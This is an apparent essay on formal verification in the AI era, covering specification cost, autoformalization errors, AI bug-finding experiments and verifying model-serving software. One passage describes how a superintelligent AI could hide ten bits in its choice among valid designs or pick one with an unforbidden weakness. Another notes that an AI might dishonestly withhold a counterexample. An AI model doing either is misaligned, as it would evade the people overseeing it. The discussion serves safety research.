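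### Proving AI safe or securing the software around it

Most of this group now supports the narrower goal. Gekker and colleagues explicitly focus on the systems around a model, as do the Singapore recommendations on verification. The ARIA-funded Keystone project, which Donaldson joined, has the same focus.

Dalrymple has also narrowed what he would try to prove about the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that a piece of DNA was harmless. Dalrymple would instead use robots to mass-produce protective masks, and would prove only that the factory can make nothing else. This avoids Dickson's objection that nobody can model a virus inside a human body, though someone still has to check that the real factory matches the model used in the proof.

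The result is close to the limited role that Hatfield-Dodds recommended for formal verification when he called it overrated. Supporters of proof have moved closer to his view of the larger promises, but the complaint that proofs take too much work is now out of date. None of this is evidence of what he or Dickson thinks today.

The larger ambition continues as long-term research. ARIA is still paying for a mathematical language that could describe power grids, supply chains and drug factories, and Dalrymple expects useful tools by the end of 2027. He points out that such a world model has to support proofs, for example that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but does not have to predict events. Omohundro's argument about the weight on a spring worked the same way. Dalrymple thinks such a model is possible because the best scientific theories are short, even when their consequences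 are complicated. But he estimates that many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit it with AI's help.

Even then, he would restrict a superintelligent AI to problems with exactly one correct answer. If 1,024 designs all met a specification, the AI could hide ten bits of information in its choice (2^10 = 1,024), or pick the one design with a weakness that nobody had thought to forbid. If only one answer qualifies, the AI can only supply that answer or withhold it. Dalrymple estimates that such single-answer tasks account for 5% to 12% of economic output, so companies and governments would have to give up most of what they want from such a system.

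## Is writing the specification now the main cost?

The freedom that worries Dalrymple often gets into specifications by accident, even when people are only describing how to sort a list.

### How a sorting specification fails

If the output is the list b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, the requirement that it be in order is

bᵢ ≤ bⱼ whenever i < j

An empty list satisfies this, so the programmer must add that the output is a rearrangement of the input. She might express this by requiring every value in the input to appear in the output, and every value in the output to appear in the input. A program could then turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and lose an item. To prevent this, she has to count:

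every value v appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input

If a specification requires a sorting program's output to be in order and to contain each item as many times as the input does, a list of numbers has only one correct output. A list of customers sorted by age can have several, because two customers who are both 40 can come in either order, and whoever writes the specification must decide whether that matters. The specification also sets no limit on running time, so a program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements.

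In *rewrite all the code all the time*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests thinking about such gaps by imagining a government that hires two contractors who are bitter rivals. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it. The first has to assume that the second will read every line as uncharitably as possible.

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares long specifications, such as the formal definition of C that a verified compiler needs, to long programs, which always have bugs. But a short requirement can also have a condition that is easy to miss. The proof that the compression library lean-zip gives back the original data takes about 32,000 lines, yet the theorem de Moura presented in May covers only data smaller than 1 GiB, according to the site of AI Engineer (2026), a conference for AI developers. A two-hour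 video can be larger than that, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the library will give it back intact.

### What seL4 would cost with cheaper proofs

Suppose that proof takes a share p of a project's total effort and then becomes k times cheaper. The remaining share, 1 − p, costs as much as before, so the total cost falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. However large k becomes, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − p). If p is 80%, even free proofs would make the project only five times cheaper.

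For seL4, the verified microkernel, p was about 80%. Klein lists the effort for each part of the project. The abstract specification describes what every system call should do. The team also wrote a prototype of the kernel in the programming language Haskell and built a translator to turn it into a second, more detailed specification in Isabelle. The proof figure below leaves out the nine person-years spent on general tools and libraries.

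| Part of the seL4 project | Person-months | Share of effort | Share if proof were 10 times cheaper | Share if proof were 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 24 | 15% | 52% | 70% |
| Translator for the detailed specification | 3 | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| C code | 2 | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Proof | 132 | 80% | 29% | 4% |

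Cutting the effort spent on proofs by a factor of 10 would have cut the whole project's effort by a factor of 3.6, and cutting it by a factor of 100 would have cut the total by a factor of 4.8. The limit is a factor of five, reached if the proofs took no effort at all. Counting the tools and libraries as part of the proof work raises its share of the total effort to 88% and the limit to a factor of about eight.

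How much cheaper proof would have to become before specification cost more in a project like seL4 depends on what counts as specification. If only the abstract specification counts, proof must become 33 times cheaper, and by then most of the money goes into design. The prototype and translator produced the detailed specification, and if they count too, proof only has to become a little over four times cheaper. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered. That is fair if the prototype and translator are included, but the abstract specification alone took four person-months.

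The effort counted as proof work also includes some specification work. The first stage of the proof led the team to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made verification easier. If revising the abstract specification took even a twentieth of the 132 months, it took longer than writing the first version.

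Estimates of k vary widely. Cook calculates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, whereas the AI took 17, which makes k nearly 8,000. A reader replied that the computing probably cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which makes k closer to ten. The second comparison is the right one for a budget. Ilya Sergey's proof about the Move language took 27 days instead of an estimated five to six months, which suggests that AI cut the working time by a factor of about six. Either of these lower figures is enough to make specification, broadly defined, cost more than proof on a project like seL4.

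The table covers building a system once, but most software keeps changing. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many, perhaps most, changes to ordinary programs also change what the program is supposed to do. An AI may be able to repair the proof, but someone has to decide what the new specification should be. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) says verification is rare in production software because writing and maintaining a formal model has usually cost more than it was worth. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn that devising the model and the properties to check can be as complicated as writing the code.

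### Dodds on specifications that don't exist

seL4 is also a favourable case, because its designers could describe precisely what a microkernel should do. Mike Dodds, the verification specialist who tested Claude Code's proofs, argues that this is rare. His June 2025 essay, Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, begins by separating difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Suppose that aliens will spare humanity only if it produces a fully verified version of gcc within a year. Dodds thinks that enough mathematicians with enough money could do it, because CompCert has already established how to verify a compiler. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser, money might not help, since nobody knows what statement the mathematicians should prove.

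Dodds explains the difference by describing what useful formal specifications have in common. They use fairly simple mathematics and make the system easier to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. Designers and users agree that the system should match them, and small changes to the system don't alter them much. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit this kind of specification, and they are also the famous successes of formal verification. Dodds therefore proposes that verification is merely expensive once a good specification exists, but he calls systems that have one a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

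Most other systems have too many informal specifications, such as manuals, slide decks, tests and user stories (short accounts of what a user wants to do). For an old system, the only specification may be its current behaviour, so any change to that behaviour counts as a mistake.

Dodds knows the problem from the PDF format. People blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader is built to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Two readers can then display the same file differently, and it isn't clear whether the file is a PDF at all. A large proportion of real files are ambiguous in this way. Galois spent several years formalizing the format for DARPA, the American military research agency, working closely with the industry's PDF Association. Dodds says the resulting specification neither describes how real readers behave nor settles how they should.

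He concludes that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want".

This argument is persuasive about complete specifications, but "stuck" is too strong. An engineer can prove that a PDF reader never crashes on any file without deciding which files are really PDFs, much as Claude did for its 239 fuzz-test entry points. A company could also publish a strict definition of PDF and sell a reader that rejects everything else, but its customers would be angry when their old documents didn't open. The difficulty is getting millions of people to accept a definition, and a better prover wouldn't help with that.

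Dodds is fairly hopeful. He acknowledges that compilers and microkernels seem easy to specify only because researchers spent half a century working out how, so other kinds of system may become easier to specify too. In the meantime, he recommends partial specifications that, like test cases, help developers immediately.

### Runtime Verification's claim that the bottleneck has moved

By September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus were saying that Dodds's prediction had come true. In their response to Cherny's post about the Claude Agent SDK, they wrote that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions and assumptions.

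They give the example of a concurrent queue, which several threads add items to and take items from at the same time. Before anyone can prove it correct, an engineer must choose what "correct" means. She might require that items leave in the order they arrived, that each operation appear to happen in a single instant, or that some thread can always make progress even if another stalls. She must also choose her assumptions, including whether the program can run out of memory. If she assumes it can't, she may get a valid proof for a queue that silently drops items when memory is full.

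The engineer does have to make these choices, but computer scientists have studied each of these properties for decades, so she can select from well-known definitions. Specifying a browser would be much harder. Runtime Verification also earns money from this kind of expertise, but Kleppmann (2025), who had no such product to sell, likewise expected in *Prediction* that the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. Congdon, a software engineer, worries that too few people will be able to review the result. He quotes a joke that every expert in the modelling language TLA+ would fit on a large school bus. If so, it may be harder to hire someone for a month of specification work than for a month of programming.

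Writing specifications also exposes bugs, a benefit that a count of months leaves out. Runtime Verification (2026) reports that its engineers found a bug in Linux while specifying the code that isolates containers, before they got to the proof. Half of the changes to seL4's specifications also concerned bugs. Developers would otherwise have had to find such bugs by testing, or leave them for users and attackers to find, so the effort of writing a specification is partly offset.

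### Chlipala's case for verifying more

Chlipala argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that verifying more of a system can leave people with fewer specifications to trust, even though a larger system seems to need more of them, with more chances to get one wrong. One of his examples is a controller for a lightbulb connected to the internet. He and his colleagues verified all the controller's digital parts together, from the application down to the design of the processor.

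The parts of such a system meet at interfaces, where both sides must use the same definitions. The programmer and the compiler need the same definition of the programming language, and the compiler and the processor need the same definition of each instruction. The specification of one interface can be as long as a book. Suppose the proof about the application assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a harmless default value, while the proof about the compiler assumes that no program ever does this. The compiler may then delete safety checks that seem unnecessary, and the lightbulb can malfunction even though both proofs are valid.

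Chlipala's remedy is to combine the proofs into one theorem inside a single proof assistant. Let H be the formal description of how the hardware behaves, I the specification of the processor's instructions, and T the requirement for the lightbulb. If

H implies I, and I implies T,

then H implies T, and I has disappeared from the result. Suppose that I contains a mistake. If the processor doesn't satisfy the faulty version, nobody can prove that H implies I. If the faulty version is too weak for the software to rely on, nobody can prove that I implies T. If both proofs succeed anyway, the mistake makes no difference to T. A sceptical auditor therefore has to read only H and T, however many interfaces lie between them.

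The reasoning is correct, and the method greatly reduces what people must read. Someone still has to write I, but an AI can draft it, and nobody has to trust the draft. The method can't reveal a mistake in T or a problem that T doesn't mention, such as a secret that leaks through the timing of the lightbulb's responses. H is also difficult in practice because, according to a commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, nobody has released a complete machine-readable model of any hardware in production use.

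Chlipala also thinks that T can be weak and still valuable. In *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, he considers an internet service that adds positive numbers, where the specification requires only that the answers be positive. Although this specification doesn't mention hackers, it rules out any flaw that would let an attacker run arbitrary code, because the attacker could then make the service answer zero. It protects the customer less well than the machine, since it allows the service to answer 7 when asked for 2 + 3. It also allows a smaller flaw that lets an attacker swap one positive answer for another.

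Chlipala's most ambitious idea is to change what people need to specify. Specification elicitation means finding out from people, documents and existing code what a system is supposed to do. Chlipala told the *Cyberpocalypse* proposal's writer that eliciting specifications from old code won't matter much in the long run. His example was control software in a nuclear power plant, designed decades ago by engineers whose kind of expertise is no longer available. Reconstructing the requirements for that one program would be dangerous. He expects AI to redesign the whole plant instead, with a simpler specification tied to the basic goal of producing electricity safely.

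"Producing electricity safely" is easy to say in English but hard to specify formally. The plant's old software may contain an odd rule because of how a particular valve sticks or how operators behave in an emergency. A redesigned plant may not need that rule, but its designers will need a world model covering radiation, earthquakes and whatever can go wrong with the new valves. Dickson's objection about the physical world would apply in full. The old plants will also keep running for years while people design and build the new ones.

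In *abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility*, Chlipala describes a fully automated factory whose formal specification would cover the goods it makes and the toxic emissions it must not release. Inside the walls, AI systems could reorganize everything as they liked, with no people to injure and no natural language to misread. He admits that the outer specification would be hard to get right because it must describe the relevant physics, and that formal requirements will never capture every aspect of life. He also doesn't dispute that the important work lies in specifications, and he expects companies to regenerate their code routinely while keeping their specifications as the lasting asset. He disagrees with Dodds mainly about how many specifications people will need and how free people will be to choose systems that are easy to specify.

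### Statements that are easy to write, share or revise

Another commenter on the *Cyberpocalypse* proposal thinks it overstates how hard it is to elicit specifications. Nobody may know the full specification of Linux, but it is easy to specify a sandbox that programs can't escape. The specification is that no program inside the sandbox can write to a file outside it. If engineers prove this from a model of the machine, the specification of Linux becomes an internal detail that nobody outside the project has to read.

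The commenter concedes that the sandbox specification is useless alone, since a computer that runs nothing satisfies it. He would add a proof that the modified Linux behaves like the original on almost all inputs. This uses the existing software as its own specification, so nobody has to work out what Linux is supposed to do. But the modified version would keep the original's bugs on those inputs, and someone would have to define the exceptions. The sandbox sentence also doesn't prevent a program from reading private files or sending them over the network. People who want to confine an AI system would need several such sentences, though probably not thousands.

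Evan Miyazono, whom the *Cyberpocalypse* proposal cites, advocates libraries of specifications that developers can reuse. If n projects share a specification, the work of writing it falls to one nth per project, and someone is more likely to notice mistakes because more people rely on it. Mathlib is already a shared library of this kind for mathematics. Libraries should work well for components that many programs share, such as encryption or a concurrent queue, but they won't supply the rules that one hospital uses to allocate its beds.

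Specifications are also easier to correct when proofs take less work. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes writing a specification as a loop of conversation and revision. For example, someone asks for a daily average, and a colleague asks whether that means the mean or the median. The seL4 team went through this loop very slowly. The first stage of its proof took eight person-years and led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification, or one for every six person-days. If the proof had taken a hundredth of the work, the team would have made a change for every half hour of work.

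Making proofs easier may also make more specifications worth writing. Galois describes formal specifications as all-or-nothing, because a specification without a completed proof has brought developers little benefit. If an AI can usually complete the proof, a developer who writes a specification is much less likely to waste the effort.

Faster proving doesn't reveal a forgotten requirement, however, because a program can still be proved to meet the incomplete specification. A programmer can sometimes find the omission by trying to prove that any two programs meeting the specification always give the same output for the same input. The first sorting specification fails this test, since both a correct sorting program and one that returns an empty list meet it. The final version passes for lists of numbers. But specifications for larger systems usually allow some differences in output on purpose,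 so their writers have to judge which differences matter.

### Crashes, correctness and harm

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people have gone from asking how they could prove something about a program to asking what they can prove about it. Whether writing the specification is the largest part of the work depends on the kind of property they choose to prove.

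Generic properties, such as never crashing or never reading the wrong memory, mean almost the same thing for every program. One statement can serve thousands of libraries, so writing it adds negligible work for each. Someone also has to describe the processor and the operating system, but projects can share those descriptions too. For these properties, most of the work is still in finding and checking proofs, fixing the bugs that turn up, and repeating the process when the code changes, so writing the specification is not the bottleneck.

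Functional properties describe what a particular program is supposed to do, and writing them down is the largest part of the work for some programs but not others. Microsoft's SymCrypt team verifies cryptographic code against published standards that experts have already debated. Son Ho, a member of the team, told Lean FRO that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it", so neither proof nor specification seems to be holding the team back. Compilers are similar, although the definition of a programming language is much longer. For a browser, a PDF reader or a company's payroll system, there is no agreed description of what the program should do, and specification is probably already the largest part of the work of proving that it does its job. Most software is like this. People can still prove generic properties of it, along with a few important rules, such as that payroll never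 pays the same invoice twice.

Social properties, such as the requirement that a system do no harm, depend on how people live and what they value. Calling specification the main cost is misleading here, because nobody knows how to write such a specification and so nobody can estimate the work involved. In the formula, 1 − p has no known value, and increasing k doesn't help to find it. Chlipala accepts that people may give a superintelligent AI so much latitude that what it should do will "defy concise specification".

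Supporters of proof-based AI safety often replace a social property with a functional one, such as an AI being unable to write outside its sandbox. These substitutes are much more practical when proofs take little work. People still have to judge how much of the feared harm a substitute would prevent, and no proof assistant can check that judgment.

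## Can AI write specifications that people can check?

If AI could write the specifications too, the hardest part of verification might become checking whether they are right. AI already drafts some specifications, including libsignal's, but nothing rejects a bad specification the way a kernel rejects a bad proof.

### Why specifications are harder to train on than proofs

A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal original. Even familiar notation can have several formal meanings. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six for the integral sign. On one reading, the integral of 1 from 3 to 1 is −2, because swapping the limits changes the sign. On another, it is 0, because the integral is over the numbers that are at least 3 and at most 1, and there are none. Both readings can be written in valid Lean, and only the person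 who wrote the integral knows which one she meant.

It is difficult to train an AI to translate statements into Lean. A lecture at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, explains that Lean can easily check every candidate proof, but no proof can show that a statement was translated correctly. One of its examples is the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Suppose an AI reversed the inequality by mistake, so that the Lean statement was about primes less than 2. There are none, so the statement is true and easy to prove. If developers rewarded the AI whenever Lean accepted a proof, they would reward this mistake.

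AlphaProof could train on badly translated problems because each one was still a problem to solve. A model learning to write specifications can't use bad translations this way, because accurate translation is the task it is being trained to do.

A model could be rewarded for writing statements that compile. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates what AI-written Lean statements mean as well as whether they compile. Of the aids it examines, giving the model Lean's error messages did most to produce valid statements, but it also left more statements that compiled and meant something else. One would expect this, because the error messages contain no information about what the person intended.

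Developers could also reward a model for matching a formal statement that a person has already written. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, an automatic measure that tries to prove each of two statements from the other. Its results correlate strongly with human judgment, and the paper also provides 3,752 annotated examples for testing similar measures. But BEq+ requires a correct statement to compare against, so it is useful for benchmarks and not for a new program that has no such statement.

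Another weakness of comparing theorems this way is that it requires a deliberately limited prover. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" mean different things, but both are true, so a strong prover can derive each from the other by proving it from scratch. Program specifications mostly avoid this problem because two of them are equivalent only if they accept the same outputs for every input, and a stronger prover makes that comparison more useful.

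The 2025 benchmark CLEVER used this kind of comparison. The AI had to write a specification that was provably equivalent to a hidden one written by a human. VERINA relied more on examples, checking whether the AI's specification accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones. Both were hard for the models of the time. Claude Code's high success rates on CLEVER by May 2026 are good evidence that AI can formalize what someone clearly intends, but most software doesn't come with a clear intention.

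### Two kinds of autoformalization

In their October 2026 paper, Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people often call by the same name. In one, someone has already translated a theorem's statement correctly, and the AI turns an informal proof into one that Lean accepts. In the other, the AI translates an entire text, including its definitions and statements, and has to preserve the meaning throughout.

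They argue that successfully translating a proof into Lean is little evidence that the original proof is correct. For example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the original proof was still wrong. This is a natural result of revising the code until Lean accepts it, since replacing a faulty step is the easiest way to deal with it.

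Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Lean proof that accompanies it. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, and the solution's derivatives, using the derivatives of a given function. The paper's bound requires four more derivatives of the given function than of the solution. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. In a later step about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method, and the two bounds are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

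This conclusion is about whether the two proofs match. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The extra derivative does not invalidate the Lean proof, because the function involved has derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version of the lemma can't rely on the Lean proof to verify it.

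AI also helped expose these mismatches. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They still had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they found delicate and very time-consuming.

For software, a mismatch between an English proof and a formal one hardly matters. Nobody writes an English proof that libexpat never crashes, so Claude's Rocq proof has no English version to match. Errors in the formal statement being proved matter much more. An AI that drafts a specification from a manual or a conversation has to translate informal requirements into such a statement, which is harder than translating a proof.

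### What the hardness theorem assumes

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can do the harder kind perfectly. They imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial equation from a numbered list and defines n as the smallest whole number, starting from 0, for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers. The textbook then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then no n fits the definition, so r does not exist. In that case, they argue, the remark has no faithful translation, and a trustworthy AI should refuse to translate it. So the AI has to work out whether such an n exists before it translates the remark.

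They prove that no algorithm can do this for every equation on the list when the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. This remains true even if the algorithm can consult an oracle that instantly determines whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary algorithm can do in general. The AI could use the oracle to check whether a search for solutions would ever succeed for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on. It would eventually reach any n that had no solution, but if every n had one, it would go on checking forever. The theorem shows that no other method would work for every equation either. They informally describe faithful autoformalization as "harder than any computational problem" because more elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit.

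The theorem applies to an AI that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It doesn't cover an AI that is allowed to say it doesn't know, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy AI would often have to say this. An AI could also write the hidden assumption into the statement, as "if such an n exists, then …". An engineer would probably prefer this because she could see the assumption, though Bastounis and colleagues might object that it changes the textbook's meaning.

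Results like this one concern the worst case. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it does not show how often an AI will misread an ordinary requirement. Similarly, AI systems have proved many open conjectures even though no algorithm can decide every mathematical question.

Their example of how a translation goes wrong is more worrying in practice. Lean's library has an operation that returns the smallest member of a set of whole numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If an AI uses it to define n and no suitable n exists, the code sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r without warning.

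Software specifications can fail in the same way. Lean also treats any number divided by zero as 0. Suppose a specification requires a server's average response time to be below two seconds, and defines the average as the total time divided by the number of responses. A server that never responds has an average of 0, so it meets the requirement.

Meta's project to formalize 26 textbooks, which reported about 45,000 verified declarations, suggests that such problems are common when AI translates whole texts. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. For one book, the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, but a user could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the algebraic geometry the AI had proved was exactly what Mathlib already contained. These comments cover particular books and are not a systematic audit, but they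 are serious enough to make the project's totals a poor measure of what it achieved.

The Meta team checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly by having other AI systems judge them. Those judgments are also the obvious source of a reward for training. But if the judge accepts the kinds of error that the translator makes, training will produce more of them.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

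A textbook gives an AI something to translate, but the rules a real system must obey are often undocumented. Engler, Chen and colleagues pointed this out in 2001 in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*. They extracted rules from the source code and looked for contradictions. For example, if a function uses a pointer and afterwards checks whether it is null, the programmer has treated the pointer first as certainly valid and then as possibly invalid, and one of these must be a mistake.

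Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tests how well language models can recover the implicit rules for how software should work. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with these rules, and it rarely causes the crashes that automatic tools look for.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment on 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including nine from the database SQLite and eight from image-png, a library for reading images. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. In half of the trials they also supplied the rule that the bug violated, and in the rest the model had to infer it. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

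The researchers compared four methods. In code review, the model explored the code as an agent. In informal proof, it tried to argue in ordinary language that the code was correct. The other two combined the model with fuzzing or with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values to find which inputs lead to each path through the code.

| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when the researchers supplied the rule |
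|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Once given the rule, the model found almost everything by reading and reasoning. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in knowing what the code was supposed to do, which supports Dodds's emphasis on specifications. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much a specification would help, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, which also narrowed where the model had to look. A full specification of SQLite would contain a great many rules, and the code obeys nearly all of them.

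Newer models are much better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All the bugs were public, some since 2016, so the models' training data may have included them. That can't explain the previously undisclosed bugs that the researchers found in macOS, the Rust compiler and other software in a separate round of tests.

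An inferred rule is a guess about what the programmers wanted. Guessing is fairly safe in a search for bugs, because the developers look at each report and can say that the behaviour was intended. It is riskier in a specification, because if an AI infers a rule from faulty code and the rule describes the bug, a proof that the program meets the specification will show that it has the bug.

### Trying out an AI's draft

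Formalizing with an AI can make it harder to notice a bad definition. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington programming-languages group UW PLSE, describes one researcher's experience of working with an agent. The researcher normally starts from the theorem's statement and fills in the proof step by step. The agent instead wrote a whole proof containing errors, read Lean's error messages and repaired the proof from the middle. It also wrote the definition of rounding. A person supervising an agent may see little except whether the errors are gone, and so may not keep looking at the statement as they would when working down from it.

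People can compensate by testing the specification, as Donaldson recommends. Suppose a company wants its payment system never to pay the same invoice twice, and an AI formalizes this as

no two payments have the same invoice number

An accountant can test this draft rule by having an AI try to prove something that should follow from it, such as that no supplier receives more than the total of its invoices. The proof fails because the rule doesn't require a payment to equal the amount on the invoice. The system could make a single £1,000 payment for a £100 invoice.

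The same approach works for definitions. The agent in UW PLSE's account defined rounding up as a relation, which specifies whether a number y counts as x rounded up. Such a definition can accidentally allow two answers or none, so it is worth proving that every x has exactly one. Lee gives an example from algebra in which the definition is sound but may look incomplete. The definition of a group needs to require only that every element has a left inverse, while many readers expect inverses on both sides. A short proof that the left inverse also works on the right shows that the definition omits nothing.

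Proving a specification's consequences can't reveal a missing requirement that nobody thinks to ask about. The proofs are also misleading if the specification contradicts itself, because every expected consequence then follows. To rule out a contradiction, someone should also produce at least one program that meets the specification.

The accountant can also try examples, such as two suppliers who both use the invoice number 1001. The draft forbids the company from paying the second supplier, and she can see at once that this is wrong. A computer can find some of these examples. yamafaktory's *Formal*, a small open-source tool, looks for counterexamples to each proposed property. For the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, it returns the list 0, 1. It can't detect that someone has chosen the wrong property.

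The tool also compares a function's Lean model with the real code on a list of inputs. Its sample list includes negative numbers, which matter because the remainder when −7 is divided by 3 is 2 in Lean and −1 in C. With only positive inputs, the two would appear to agree. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies the idea to whole systems. The company, which sells software testing, used AI to help model two working implementations of Raft, including Etcd's, which an AI had previously described by copying a published paper. In trace validation, engineers record what the real software does and check that the model permits it. This catches a model that forbids something the software does, but not one that permits too much, since every recording will pass.

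Another way to test the draft is to look for a useless program that satisfies it. For example, a payment system that never pays anyone meets the invoice rule. An AI could act as Chlipala's rival contractor by writing the worst program it can, together with a proof that the program meets the specification. The accountant then only has to decide whether she would accept the program's behaviour, without reading any formulas. However, if the AI finds no objectionable program, there may still be one that it missed or dishonestly withheld.

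The company could also ask several AI systems to formalize the rule independently and have a prover compare the results. One system might identify an invoice by its number and another by its number and supplier. The prover would find that the two versions disagree about the two invoices numbered 1001, and the accountant could decide which version is right. A single model may also give different answers if someone rewords the request. Researchers have seen this when models translate questions into database queries, and Moore and Shah (2025) tested for it in autoformalization, using paraphrases of standard mathematical problems. But models can agree and still be wrong, because they might all overlook the same case, such as a supplier sending the same bill again under a new number.

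An AI that hasn't seen the original request can translate the formal statement back into English for a reader who doesn't know Lean. The reader then compares the two English versions. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation needs checking as much as the original translation into Lean. An error could survive the comparison in their own example. An AI asked to explain the Lean definition of n might well call it "the smallest number for which the equation has no solution". That matches the textbook exactly but omits that n becomes 0 when no such number exists.

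Asking the AI to list every default value and special case would help, but it would lengthen what people must read, which is already as long as a book for a program like libsignal.

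## Do cheaper proofs help to verify an AI model itself?

A computer runs a language model by evaluating one mathematical function repeatedly, so the software that does this has a shorter specification than most programs of its size. Claims about how the function behaves are harder to state or prove, and claims about what happens when people act on its outputs are harder still.

| Claim | Main obstacle | Effect of cheaper proofs |
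|---|---|---|
| The server computes the model's function correctly | Long proofs about heavily optimized code | Large |
| A particular reply came from a particular model | The computing that each cryptographic proof takes | Indirect |
| Small changes to one input barely change the output | The number of cases to check | Small |
| The model answers at least 95% of inputs correctly | Nobody can explain the weights well enough for a short proof | Small |
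| The model's actions cause no harm | Nobody has the specification or the world model | Almost none |

### The code that runs a model

Donaldson's Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, takes the text so far as a list of tokens and computes the next token. If F is this function for a given set of weights, the specification is roughly

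for every request t₁, …, tₙ, the server returns F(t₁, …, tₙ)

The code is much more complicated than the specification, because computing F in the obvious way is slow. Donaldson mentions three common optimizations. Paged attention stores the intermediate results for a conversation in scattered blocks of memory. Prefix caching reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text, and continuous batching adds new requests to a group as others finish. These techniques put data from many customers on the same chip, and a mistake in the cache could make one customer's answer depend on another's prompt. Code that meets the specification can't make this mistake, because F receives only the customer's own tokens.

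A specification that defines only the server's output doesn't cover timing. A request whose opening is already in the cache finishes sooner, so an attacker could send guesses, time the replies and learn that somebody else had sent the same text. Rounding also complicates the specification. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Batching can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the server may not return exactly the specified output. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how large a difference to allow, and even a tiny difference can occasionally change the next token.

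Experts can probably settle these questions. Most of the remaining work is finding invariants for caches and writing long proofs about optimized code, which AI now does well.

### Proving which model answered

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces a separate cryptographic proof for each reply, whereas a theorem of the kind Keystone wants would cover every request in advance. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't check which model answered them. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the reply.

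With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. Each reply then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short, can be checked without further contact with the provider, and reveals nothing about the weights.

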